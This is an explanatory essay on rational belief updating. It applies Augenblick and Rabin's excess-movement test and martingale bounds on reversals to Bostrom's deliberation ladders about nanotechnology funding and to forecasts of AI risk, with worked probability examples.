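# Excess belief movement and what frequent sign flips reveal about reasoning on AI strategy

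## Crucial considerations, sign flips and rational belief

Excess belief movement is the amount by which a person changes their mind beyond what they have learned. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a rational reasoner's changes of mind must, on average, come with a matching fall in uncertainty. Someone whose beliefs keep swinging widely but who remains just as unsure is probably making a mistake, and an observer can tell this without knowing which belief is right. This test is worth trying on strategy for artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies, because people who think hard about it often find their verdict switching between "this helps" and "this harms".

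### The nanotechnology ladder

A well-known case of such switching comes from *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), a talk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave in July 2014. He was speaking at a conference on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as it can with limited resources. Bostrom asked whether to favour more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. His reasoning, parts of which he credited to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, runs as follows.

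1. Nanotechnology has many possible uses in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. Fund it.
2. It could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction, which might threaten humanity's survival. Do not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it. Should responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, and the danger will be greater. Fund it.
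4. The responsible people are already ahead, however. Extra money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. Do not add funding.
5. Hardly anybody is preparing, and nobody will until a massive project is under way. A project that begins earlier begins from a lower technical base and takes longer to finish, so the period of serious preparation is longer too. Push as hard as possible, now.
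6. The risk depends on more than preparation. If superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance came first, they might remove the danger from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do nothing about the dangers they pose. Humanity will have to face those dangers anyway, so nanotechnology had better come later. Oppose extra funding.
7. Opposition would make enemies of the nanotechnologists and look anti-science to other researchers, which would hamper more specific efforts with a better chance of success. Do not oppose the funding. Befriend the scientists and press for safeguards.

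That makes six reversals in seven steps, and Bostrom's slides include an eighth step, which he left blank. He also calls the technology "X-Tech" in the slides, since the same template fits other inventions with large benefits and large dangers.

Bostrom calls an argument or fact a crucial consideration if it would overturn the conclusion reached without it. His analogy is a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose and the direction it gave was meaningless. The EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* traces the term to an article Bostrom published in 2007, before the talk. A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about one goal that point in alternating directions. The EA Forum page has a shorter ladder about diet. An altruist gives up animal products because of factory farming, then takes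 them up again, reasoning that demand for meat gives more animals a life. The altruist then decides that those lives contain more suffering than good, and becomes vegan again for a different reason than the first time.

Before the ladder about nanotechnology, Bostrom's talk presented one about voting. It starts with the argument that one vote will not decide an election, so there is no point in going to the polls. But the stakes for millions of people are so high that even a tiny chance of deciding the election makes the trip worthwhile. If the result is that close, though, either the candidates are equally good or voters are poor judges of them, which weakens the case for voting. Bostrom stopped after ten rungs because he had run out of steam, and he did not suppose that the ladder ended there. He asked "how much reason do you really think you have" for a conclusion if you just happen to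 have stopped at that rung. The question applies with more force to nanotechnology, where the decision matters more and nobody can identify a last rung either.

He offered four explanations of why ladders arise for utilitarians, who judge an action by its effect on the welfare of everybody, including people in the very distant future. First, nobody has experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years comparable to the experience billions of people have of trying to live an ordinary good life, with constant feedback on what works. Second, the goal is hard to understand, for example if the universe is infinite and no action can change the total amount of good in it. Third, humanity may stand fairly near a turning point in history, close enough to make out some of the forces that will shape the future but too far away to see what to do about them. Fourth, the concepts that reveal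 such arguments may be recent, so that people are still working through the first discoveries.

All these explanations attribute the reversals to the subject and make them look like discoveries. Another explanation is that the reasoner is at fault, perhaps because a person on a deliberation ladder gives too much weight to the latest argument. The lack of feedback fits this account as well as it fits Bostrom's, because without feedback nothing corrects either a mistaken belief or an exaggerated response to a clever argument. Bostrom partly concedes the point when he advises assuming that changes in expected value are "probably smaller than they appear". If crucial considerations turn up every so often, the newest one should move a person less than it first seems to. On the slide, Bostrom glosses this advice with "quiescence search", a technique from computer chess. A program that stops calculating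 halfway through an exchange of pieces will badly misjudge the position, so it continues until the captures are over, but nobody knows how to identify the equivalent point on a deliberation ladder.

So the reversals could come from learning or from being swayed by the latest argument, and the two feel much alike from the inside. Augenblick and Rabin open with a similar puzzle about an imaginary voter, Abigail, who gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election. Two shocking revelations take her to 54% and then to 78%, an economic forecast brings her down to 44%, and she goes on like this until the result is known. A belief stream is the sequence of probabilities that one reasoner gives to one proposition over time. We could judge Abigail's stream by asking experts what each revelation meant, but most questions of long-range strategy have no such experts, so a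 test that uses only the belief stream is attractive.

### Belief as probability

The test assumes that belief comes in degrees and that the degrees obey the laws of probability. People who hold this view of rational belief are called Bayesians, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes. They often write a probability as odds, the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse with 7 to 5 odds of winning, which means it has a 7 in 12 chance of winning and a 5 in 12 chance of losing.

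Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds of a proposition by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence that is equally probable whether a hypothesis is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change its odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

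A coin example in the philosopher Kevin Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* shows how the rule works. A coin is either fair or biased so that it lands heads 70% of the time, and the reasoner starts out at 50% for each, so the odds on "fair" are 1 to 1. If the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 0.5 if it is fair and 0.7 if it is biased, the likelihood ratio for "fair" is 0.5/0.7, or 5/7. The new odds are 5 to 7, and the probability that the coin is fair drops to 5/12, about 41.7%. If the coin lands tails instead, the ratio is 0.5/0.3, or 5/3, and the probability rises to 5/8, or 62.5%.

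Suppose the second toss comes up tails. The odds that the coin is fair become 5/7 × 5/3 = 25/21, a probability of about 54%. The reasoner has gone from "probably biased" to "probably fair" while updating correctly each time. One reversal is therefore not evidence of a mistake, and neither are several small ones when the evidence is mixed.

### What a rational reasoner can expect to believe later

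If someone gives a proposition a 60% probability today but is sure that a report she will read tomorrow will justify 70%, she should move to 70% now.

The general rule is the martingale property: the average of the beliefs you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you are to end up holding each, equals the belief you hold now. The coin obeys it. Before the first toss the reasoner should give heads a probability of 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%. So she expects to land on 41.7% with probability 0.6 and on 62.5% with probability 0.4, and the average is 25% + 25%, which is the 50% she started with. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the short general proof. For a proposition H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

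P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

The left side is the present belief and the right side is the average later belief. A witch-hunter who takes either a wicked or a virtuous life as proof of guilt breaks the rule, because his confidence rises whatever he finds.

A rational person can predict the direction in which their belief will probably move, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in a 2023 essay on how worry about AI changes over time. People often think the property rules this out. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that a candidate won the election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The likely rise of one percentage point balances the unlikely fall of 99 points, so the expected change is zero. A steady drift in one direction can therefore be rational, as long as a rarer and larger move the other way was possible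 all along.

People can use this property to check their own opinions. Carlsmith imagines a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical future model, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, the person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. The probability of catastrophe should then already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. A person who says 10% today because the model is still far away is being inconsistent. Carlsmith found a similar mistake in his own work. He had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by that date at 65%, which together implied that, once such systems existed, he would on average put the risk at only about 8%. He expected to be much more worried than that, and concluded that the 5% was too low. By the same reasoning, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability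 for something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

All this holds only for later beliefs that the person has reason to trust. Someone with a fear of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once on board, and Carlsmith rightly says that they should not adopt that estimate before boarding. Dorst adds that the property can also fail for a person who is rationally unsure what the rational opinion is, as someone partway up a deliberation ladder may be.

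Suppose someone on the ladder has watched the verdict on nanotechnology switch six times, is now 80% confident that funding it does harm, and fully expects the next good argument to bring her down to 20%. If she trusts her later judgement, the rule means she cannot hold 80% now. She cannot simply move to 20% either, since she presumably expects the argument after that to send her back up. To match her expectations, her belief should lie somewhere between the two, and if it did, each new argument would move her much less. If she does not trust her later judgement, she has to explain why her present one, which she reached in the same way, deserves more trust.

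### Three things that can change sign

So far, "reversal" has referred to three different events. The probability that an action does good on balance can cross one half, the net-value estimate (the action's expected good minus its expected harm) can cross zero, or the recommended action can change.

The sign of a net-value estimate can flip while the probability of doing good stays the same. Suppose a grant has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm, so its estimated net value is 9 − 5 = +4. If a new study shows that the harm would be 150 units, the estimate falls to 9 − 15 = −6, but the probability that the grant does good is still 90%. The probability of good can also fall below 50% without flipping the sign. If the possible good is 100 units and the possible harm is 10, a fall in that probability from 60% to 40% lowers the estimate from +56 to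 +34, and the grant is still worth making.

A recommendation also depends on factors such as what else a person could do and how other people will react. On the eighth rung of the voting ladder, the voter decides that anyone so shrewd has better uses for their time, but the value of the vote has not changed. The last reversal about nanotechnology, on the seventh rung, is similar. It adds only that open opposition would backfire, which does not change the case for delaying the technology. Later in the same talk, Bostrom still lists nanotechnology among the things he would like to see progress more slowly.

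He defines a crucial consideration more formally as one that "radically changes the expected value" of pursuing some high-level goal. The basic test for excess movement instead applies to probabilities, which have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that without a known scale, no series of swings can count as too large, so estimates of net value have far more room to reverse. The nanotechnology ladder gives only verdicts, not probabilities. A belief that moved between 51% and 49% would produce the same six reversals as one that moved between 90% and 10%, but only the second would be surprising in a rational reasoner.

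## Why belief movement must match uncertainty reduction

Measuring how far a belief moves distinguishes small changes from large ones, which counting reversals does not. Augenblick and Rabin compare this movement with how much uncertainty falls. They prove that for a rational reasoner the two are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence comes in.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief stream. For the voter Abigail, who went from 35% to 54%, 78% and then 44%, the changes were 0.19, 0.24 and −0.34, and their squares sum to 0.0361 + 0.0576 + 0.1156 = 0.2093. Squaring keeps rises and falls from canceling out and makes big changes count for much more than small ones. Abigail's drop from 78% to 44% accounts for over half of her total.

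The uncertainty of a belief held at probability p is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% or 20%, 0.09 at 90% or 10%, and zero at certainty. If we count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, p(1 − p) is the squared error that someone with belief p should expect on average. At 80%, she expects to be off by 0.2 with probability 0.8 and by 0.8 with probability 0.2, so her expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

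Abigail's uncertainty was 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 at the start and is now 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464. Her uncertainty reduction is therefore −0.0189, meaning she is slightly less sure than she was before the news. Her excess movement, which is movement minus uncertainty reduction, is 0.2282. This result alone doesn't show that she is irrational, because a rational person can have positive excess movement in one stream as long as negative values in others offset it.

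### The proof

The theorem holds between any two points in time, whatever evidence arrives between them, because its proof relies only on the martingale property. Some of the evidence may be worthless, some may matter only in combination with later evidence, and some may only reveal what kind of evidence to expect next.

Consider one step, from a belief p now to a belief p′ next. Its excess movement is the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty:

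(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

Multiplying everything out gives

p′² − 2pp′ + p² − p + p² + p′ − p′².

The two p′² terms cancel, which leaves

2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′,

and this factorises into

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

Because the p′² terms cancel, the expected excess movement depends only on the average of p′, not on how widely p′ might vary. The reasoner already knows p, so the factor 2p − 1 is fixed. By the martingale property, the average of p′ is p, so the average of p − p′ is zero. The expected excess movement of the step is therefore zero.

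This holds whatever belief she starts from, so it holds for every step of a longer period. The total movement is the sum of the movements in each step. The uncertainty reductions add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end, because each step starts with the uncertainty that remained after the previous one. Since each step has an expected excess of zero, the whole period does too.

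"On average" means over all possible evidence, weighted by its true probability. A person with a bad starting belief can therefore show excess movement even if she handles all later evidence perfectly. Suppose she assigns 90% probability to each of many propositions, 60% of which are true, and then learns the answers. Her average movement is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, but her uncertainty falls by 0.09. The excess of 0.24 comes entirely from her initial overconfidence.

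### Drift back towards one half

A step in the direction of one half adds to excess movement, and a step away from it subtracts, because of the sign of the product (2p − 1)(p − p′). When p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive, so the product is positive for a step down and negative for a step up. When p is below one half, the signs are reversed.

A rational person's upward and downward changes in belief balance on average, but someone with persistent excess movement keeps becoming fairly sure and then returning to doubt. Suppose a person on a deliberation ladder is 80% sure that an action does harm, and the next argument leaves people in her position at 60% on average. Her expected excess movement from that argument is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.12.

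The factor 2p − 1 also gives more weight to steps that start from a confident belief. A ten-point fall adds 0.08 to excess movement if it starts from 90% but only 0.02 if it starts from 60%. A fall from 80% to 20% adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. All of that step's movement is excess because a person is as uncertain at 20% as at 80%.

The measure misses some obvious mistakes. The factor is zero at one half, so a person who always moves from 50% to 75%, whatever she hears, has no excess movement on those steps even though she violates the martingale property. A steady slide from 80% to 20% in sixty one-point steps produces an excess of only 0.006, because the steps from 50% down to 20% cancel nearly all the excess from the steps between 80% and 50%. Augenblick and Rabin accept that other tests are better at catching a drift towards one particular answer. They chose a measure that detects movement back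 towards one half because several common reasoning errors produce that pattern.

### Two coins and two unreliable reports

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the theorem with a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts at 25% because two heads is one of four equally likely outcomes.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
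| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement equals her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, though no single stream has exactly that movement. If the first coin lands heads, her uncertainty rises from 3/16 to 4/16, even though she has learned something and made no error. Her excess movement at that point is 1/8. If the first coin lands tails, her uncertainty falls to zero after a movement of only 1/16, and her excess movement is −1/8.

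The theorem also holds when the truth is never revealed. Suppose a person gives a proposition a 50% chance of being true, then hears two independent reports about it, each with a 3/4 chance of being right. The first report is negative and the second positive, so her belief goes from 1/2 to 1/4 and back to 1/2. The movement is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, and the uncertainty reduction is zero. Taken alone, this sequence looks like needless wavering.

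If both reports are negative, however, her belief goes from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/10. The movement is 0.085 and her uncertainty falls by 0.16, so the excess is −0.075. Reports this reliable should agree five times in eight and conflict the other three, so on average the excess from conflicts (3/8 × 0.125) cancels the shortfall from agreements (5/8 × 0.075). If the reports conflict much more often than that, she has probably overestimated how reliable they are. She could discover this from her own changes of mind, without learning whether the proposition was true.

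### The movement budget

When a proposition resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole life of the belief equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p). *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) calls this a "budget of variance" and studies how novelists and sports organisers should release information to keep an audience excited. A mystery novelist can use a few dramatic twists or many small clues, but the total expected movement is the same if readers are rational and learn the answer by the end.

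For a belief that starts at 50%, the budget is 0.25. A change of one percentage point adds 0.01², or 0.0001, of movement, so the budget allows 2,500 such changes, 100 changes of five points, or 25 changes of ten. A single jump from 80% to 20% adds 0.36, which is more than the whole budget.

The 2,500 figure is the basis of Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a post about the probability that AI will end humanity. If a person starts at 50%, moves one point at a time and gets all the evidence evenly over ten years, she should change her estimate four or five times a week. Kwa expects fewer changes in practice, because some evidence arrives in large lumps and not everybody starts at 50%. But he thinks an ideal market price would still move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. His point is that a well-informed forecaster's estimate should change often,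 so frequent small changes are no sign of bad reasoning. He does not advise anyone to try to update more often.

The size of each move matters a great deal. One person who replied to the post noticed this because their probability of doom often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from a probability of one half, the budget allows about 100 such moves, or ten a year for ten years, so the reader concluded that they were updating too much. They suspected that most of the moves came from further thinking rather than news. At one five-point move every two weeks, the budget would run out in less than four years. Kwa partly agreed, but replied that news about a single AI model can arrive gradually over more than a year, as people first see test results, then use the model, then improve it and study its safety.

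Someone objected in another reply that evidence might not arrive in small pieces. Imagine a person who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Her probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in each quiet week and jumps to 100% if disaster strikes. Her expected movement is still about 0.25, but it averages about 0.5 if the disaster happens and is almost zero if it does not.

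The budget is an average, so an individual stream can go over it or stay far below it. The number of updates also varies widely around its average. Someone who starts at 1% and moves one point at a time will take 99 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, but has an even chance of reaching 0% on the first step. The average is high because a few streams are very long.

The movement a person should expect depends on her current belief, not on how much it has already moved. At 80%, she should expect a further movement of 0.16. If she then jumps to 20%, that jump adds 0.36 to her total, and she should still expect another 0.16. Abigail's expected total was 0.2275 at the start. She has already accumulated 0.2093, but at 44% she should expect 0.2464 more. A rational person's total can exceed its initial expected value by this much, but not often. Movement is never negative, so low totals could not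 offset a large number of very high ones, which makes it possible to set limits for a single stream.

### Why the changes are squared

Adding up the plain distances, so that a fall from 80% to 20% counted as 0.6, would be simpler, but a rational person's expected total would then depend on how finely the evidence is divided. For example, a belief might start at 50% and move up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%.

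| Size of each step | Expected number of steps | Expected total distance | Expected sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 points | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 points | 250,000 | 250 | 0.25 |

All four people are rational and end up equally certain. The distance can be as large as we like while the sum of squares stays at 0.25, so no distance would show that someone was irrational.

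Squares behave this way because the square of the total change from the starting belief to the truth equals the sum of the squared steps plus twice the product of every pair of different steps. For a rational reasoner these products average zero, because the next step averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. The expected sum of the squared steps must therefore equal the expected square of the total change, which is p(1 − p), while the same equality does not generally hold for plain distances.

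Mertens and Zamir (1977), in *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale*, showed that the maximum expected distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. For a belief that starts at one half, it is roughly 0.4 times that square root, so 10,000 steps allow an expected distance of about 40. Other rational streams cover hardly any distance, even over many steps. Ely and colleagues compare football, where a belief about the winner changes slowly and occasionally jumps when somebody scores, with basketball, where it goes up and down all the time. If a football match and a basketball match both start at even odds, they have the same expected sum of squared changes, but the basketball match will usually have the greater total distance.

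Squares are not the only choice that works. The best-known alternative measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Movement is then the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between successive beliefs. For one step this is

p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The excess movement of a step is now log(p/(1 − p)) × (p − p′). This is the earlier formula with the log odds in place of 2p − 1, so it still averages zero and still detects a drift towards one half. With logarithms to base 2, a belief that starts at 50% has a budget of one bit. A jump from 80% to 20% is a movement of 1.2 bits, so the reversal exceeds the budget here too.

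The two versions differ most near certainty. A move from 99% to 90% counts for about nine times as many bits as a move from 55% to 46%, whereas the squared measure treats them alike. Measuring in bits may therefore suit questions about very small risks, where the difference between 1% and 10% matters a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin use squares because the formulas are transparent and economists already know them, but they do not argue that squares are the best choice in general.

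Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that if a measure of uncertainty and a measure of information come from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information. For the squared version, the problem could be to state a probability and receive a penalty equal to the squared error. Uncertainty is then the penalty a person expects. The squared change in her belief is how much she reduces her expected penalty, once she has the new evidence, by stating her new probability instead of her old one. In this case the theorem is almost common sense, because the penalty she expects to avoid through learning is equal to the average fall in the penalty she still faces.

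### Earlier versions of the idea

The mathematics is older than the test. Mertens and Zamir, who were studying repeated games between players with different information, noted in a footnote, without further comment, that the expected sum of squares equals p(1 − p).

In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) treated share prices as forecasts of the present value of future dividends. The error of a rational forecast must be uncorrelated with the forecast, since otherwise the forecaster could use the correlation to improve it. The variance of the outcome therefore equals the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the error, so a rational forecast cannot vary more than the outcome.

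American share prices from 1871 to 1979 moved far more than this limit allows. Even in the Great Depression, dividends on the Standard and Poor's index were substantially below their long-run trend in only four years, by 10 to 25%. That shortfall could not justify the crash in prices that began in 1929. Shiller had found similar excess volatility in bonds, and Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter had independently reached the same conclusion about shares.

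Ely and colleagues arrived at the budget while studying entertainment, and they credit a 2012 version of Augenblick and Rabin's work with making it a test of rationality. The final version of that work, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021. Its test requires fewer assumptions than Shiller's. Shiller needed a theory of what shares are worth, including the assumption that investors demand a roughly constant return, and a defender of the market can reject that theory rather than admit that prices are irrational. Testing a yes-or-no belief requires no such theory, because the probability itself determines how much movement to expect.

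## How many reversals a rational reasoner should expect

Measuring belief movement requires a full record of someone's beliefs over time, and people who change their minds about strategy seldom keep one. They are more likely to remember their verdicts and roughly how sure they were each time. That is enough to set a limit on how many reversals to expect, because a rational reasoner who is confident in a view has only a small chance of ever becoming equally confident in the opposite.

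### The reversal bound

Suppose a person is 80% sure that an action does good on balance. Let F be the probability that her belief will at some time fall to 20% or lower. If it does, the claim is at least 80% likely to be false. So the probability that her belief falls this far and the claim is false is at least 0.8 × F. This can't exceed 0.2, the total probability she gives to the claim being false, so F is at most 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.

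Once she is at 20%, she is 80% sure of the opposite, and the same argument limits her chance of ever returning to 80% to 1/4. If she has fallen below 20%, her chance of returning is smaller still. Each limit holds whatever happened before, so they multiply. The chance of two reversals is at most 1/16, and of three at most 1/64. For any confidence q above one half,

P(at least k further reversals) ≤ ((1 − q)/q)^k,

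where a reversal means a swing from a confidence of at least q on one side to at least q on the other.

The expected number of reversals is the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, and so on. At 80%, this is at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3. For general q, the bound is (1 − q)/(2q − 1).

| Confidence at each verdict | At least one more reversal | At least five more | Expected number |
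|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 43% | 1.4% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 67% | 13% | 2 |
| 55% | 82% | 37% | 4.5 |
| 51% | 96% | 82% | 24.5 |

The figures in the last three columns are maximums. A rational person who is 80% sure of a verdict should see at most a 25% chance of ever becoming 80% sure of the opposite. Someone who is 51% sure can expect to change sides as many as two dozen times.

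The computer scientist Ernest Davis gives the example of a random walk. A person steps left or right at random along a line and stops on reaching 0 or 50. At position 1 she has a 98% chance of finishing at 0, and at position 49 she has a 2% chance. If she went back and forth between those positions, she would swing between being nearly certain of finishing at 0 and nearly certain of finishing at 50, and each belief would be justified. But a walker at position 1 has only a 1 in 49 chance of reaching position 49 before she stops, so she will hardly ever make the trip twice.

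The bound uses the reasoner's own probabilities, so too many reversals, like excess movement, may come from a mistaken view of the world rather than from faulty updating.

### Six reversals about nanotechnology

Someone who climbed the nanotechnology ladder with 80% confidence in every verdict would have reversed six times. The probability of that is at most (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. With 60% confidence the limit is about 9%, and with 55% it is 30%. Six reversals could be more likely than not only if her confidence stayed below 53%. The last rung changes only what to do about the funding, so it may be fairer to count five reversals. The limit is then 1 in 1,024 at 80% confidence and 37% at 55%.

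The voting and nanotechnology ladders don't show that Bostrom reasoned badly, because neither is a dated record of one person's beliefs. He offered the voting ladder to illustrate a general phenomenon and asked his audience not to dwell on the details, and the nanotechnology ladder is partly Drexler's.

The number of reversals also depends on the order in which a speaker presents the arguments. A speaker with four arguments on one side and three on the other can alternate them and produce six reversals, or present each side in turn and produce one. The bound applies to arguments in the order a person meets them. A speaker will also choose a subject with an unusually long series of reversals. A person who has thought about a dozen such questions, and was never more than 60% sure of any answer, could rationally have reversed six times on one of them.

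The calculation implies that anyone who has really been through these reversals either was never much more than 55% or 60% sure, experienced something very unlikely, or made a mistake. People on a deliberation ladder often feel much surer than 60% at each rung, and the bound is a reason to distrust that feeling.

### Older results about crossings

A sequence with the martingale property is called a martingale. The standard example is the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Joseph Doob proved in 1953 that the expected number of times a martingale rises from below one given level to above a higher one is finite, and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the probability of at least n such rises shrinks exponentially with n.

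For beliefs, Doob's inequality gives the same answer as the table. It divides the belief's average final shortfall below the gap by the width of the gap. If a belief starts at 80% and the truth eventually comes out, the belief has a 0.2 chance of ending at zero, which is 0.2 below the lower edge of the gap between 20% and 80%. The average shortfall is 0.04, and 0.04/0.6 is 1/15. In the earlier series, the rises are the even-numbered reversals, and their probabilities, 1/16 + 1/256 + …, also add up to 1/15.

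Dubins' inequality gives a weaker limit. It caps the chance of one rise from 20% to 80% at 1/4, even for a belief that starts at 80%. Such a belief must first fall to 20%, and the chance of that fall followed by the rise is at most 1/16. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2014) explains the difference. Dubins' result covers any martingale that cannot go below zero, including a gambler's fortune, which has no ceiling. Without a ceiling, a fall can be practically certain, because a tiny chance of an enormous win balances it. A belief cannot go above 100%, so its falls are limited in the same way as its rises. Dubins published a similar result for martingales with both a floor and a ceiling in 1972.

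Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, proved the limit for beliefs by elementary means, and without assuming that successive observations are independent. He counts swings by their size, so a belief that goes from 90% to 30%, up to 95% and down to 25% has made three swings of at least 60 points even though it never returned to the same level. For an even number n of swings of size at least α, the probability is at most

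((1 − α)/(1 + α))^n.

With α = 0.6 this is (1/4)^n, as before. The limit for an odd number is slightly higher, because one swing can start from a more favourable point. For example, a single rise of 60 points can have a probability of 40% if it goes from 40% to certainty. Davis also showed that no tighter limit is possible, since for every n and α some process reaches it. Leike and Hutter add that the expected number of alternating swings of size α or more is at most 1/α, so a rational reasoner should expect at most five swings of at least 20 points over the whole life of a belief.

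Repeated swings of a given size are most likely around one half. A reader of Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) challenged his remark that volatility is fine as long as the averages work out, using an example further from one half. A belief at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and a belief at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of ever returning to 20%. The probability of ten round trips is therefore at most (7/12)¹⁰, or about 0.5%. For ten round trips between 45% and 55%, the maximum is 1.8%. Carlsmith accepted the correction. Someone's estimate of a risk can therefore move too much even if it never crosses one half and so has no sign flips to count.

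### A betting argument and an election

*Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) gives a second proof of the formula for the expected number of reversals, using bets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 100 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so the price serves as a probability in percent. If prices are rational, every trade is a fair bet and no trading plan makes money on average.

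Suppose a trader in a market on a yes-or-no question buys whichever side first reaches 80. If that side drops to 20, the trader sells it and buys the other side, which now costs 80, and repeats this until the question resolves. Each reversal loses 60, and the last contract pays 100, for a gain of 20. Since the strategy must break even on average, the expected number of reversals times 60 must equal 20, so the expected number is 1/3. This is exact if the price moves without jumps and the question resolves; otherwise it is an upper limit. Large pieces of news tend to make the price overshoot these thresholds, which reduces the number of reversals.

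Aldous applied the same reasoning to the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. Newt Gingrich's price on the market Intrade fell from 20 to 10 twice, in December 2011 and again in late January 2012, and commentators thought an unusual number of candidates had risen and fallen. If several candidates all start below a price b, the expected total number of falls from b to a lower price a is (100 − b)/(b − a), which is 8 when b is 20 and a is 10. The actual number was 7: two each for Gingrich, Sarah Palin and Tim Pawlenty, one for Rick Perry and none for Mitt Romney.

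Aldous also tested the limit on a single rise. If prices move smoothly, a candidate at price p has a p/b chance of ever reaching b. The candidates' prices add up to 100, so on average 100/b of them should reach b. Five candidates reached 20, as expected, and nine reached 16.6, where six were expected. One race is not much evidence, and he treats the rationality of market prices as a hypothesis. But a contest with no clear favourite will produce many rises and falls even if every trader is rational, so it is risky to judge rationality by impression.

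*Fluctuations of martingales and winning probabilities of game contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2013) shows that the expected number of falls can be determined without further assumptions, but the spread around it depends on how information arrives. For example, the field may narrow gradually, or candidates may be considered one at a time and either chosen or eliminated. If there are only two outcomes, the levels are equally far from one half, and the belief moves smoothly to a final answer, then the whole distribution of the number of falls is determined, because each reversal leaves the belief as far from one half as it was before, but on the other side.

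None of this applies to opinion polls. Aldous points out that polls measure whom people would vote for tomorrow, and that there is no mathematical rule for how often that changes, just as there is none for fashions in popular music. Some verdicts on strategy may be closer to polls than to forecasts. Someone who says "I currently find the case against more persuasive" can change their verdict every week without breaking any rule, as long as they don't restate it as a probability, such as 80%.

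### Limits on movement in a single stream

The reversal bound applies only to swings between two fixed levels, or at least swings of a fixed size. For irregular streams of beliefs, Augenblick and Rabin offer limits on total movement. They assume the question eventually resolves, and ask how much movement a rational reasoner would show with a probability of 5% or less. An observer who saw that much movement could reject the idea that the reasoner is rational.

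Augenblick and Rabin first show that, for beliefs that start at one half, at most 5% of streams can have movement above 5. Movement is never negative and averages 0.25 for such beliefs, so if more than 5% of streams had movement above 5, those streams alone would bring the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin then prove a limit on how widely movement can vary, which lowers the cutoff from 5 to 2.69.

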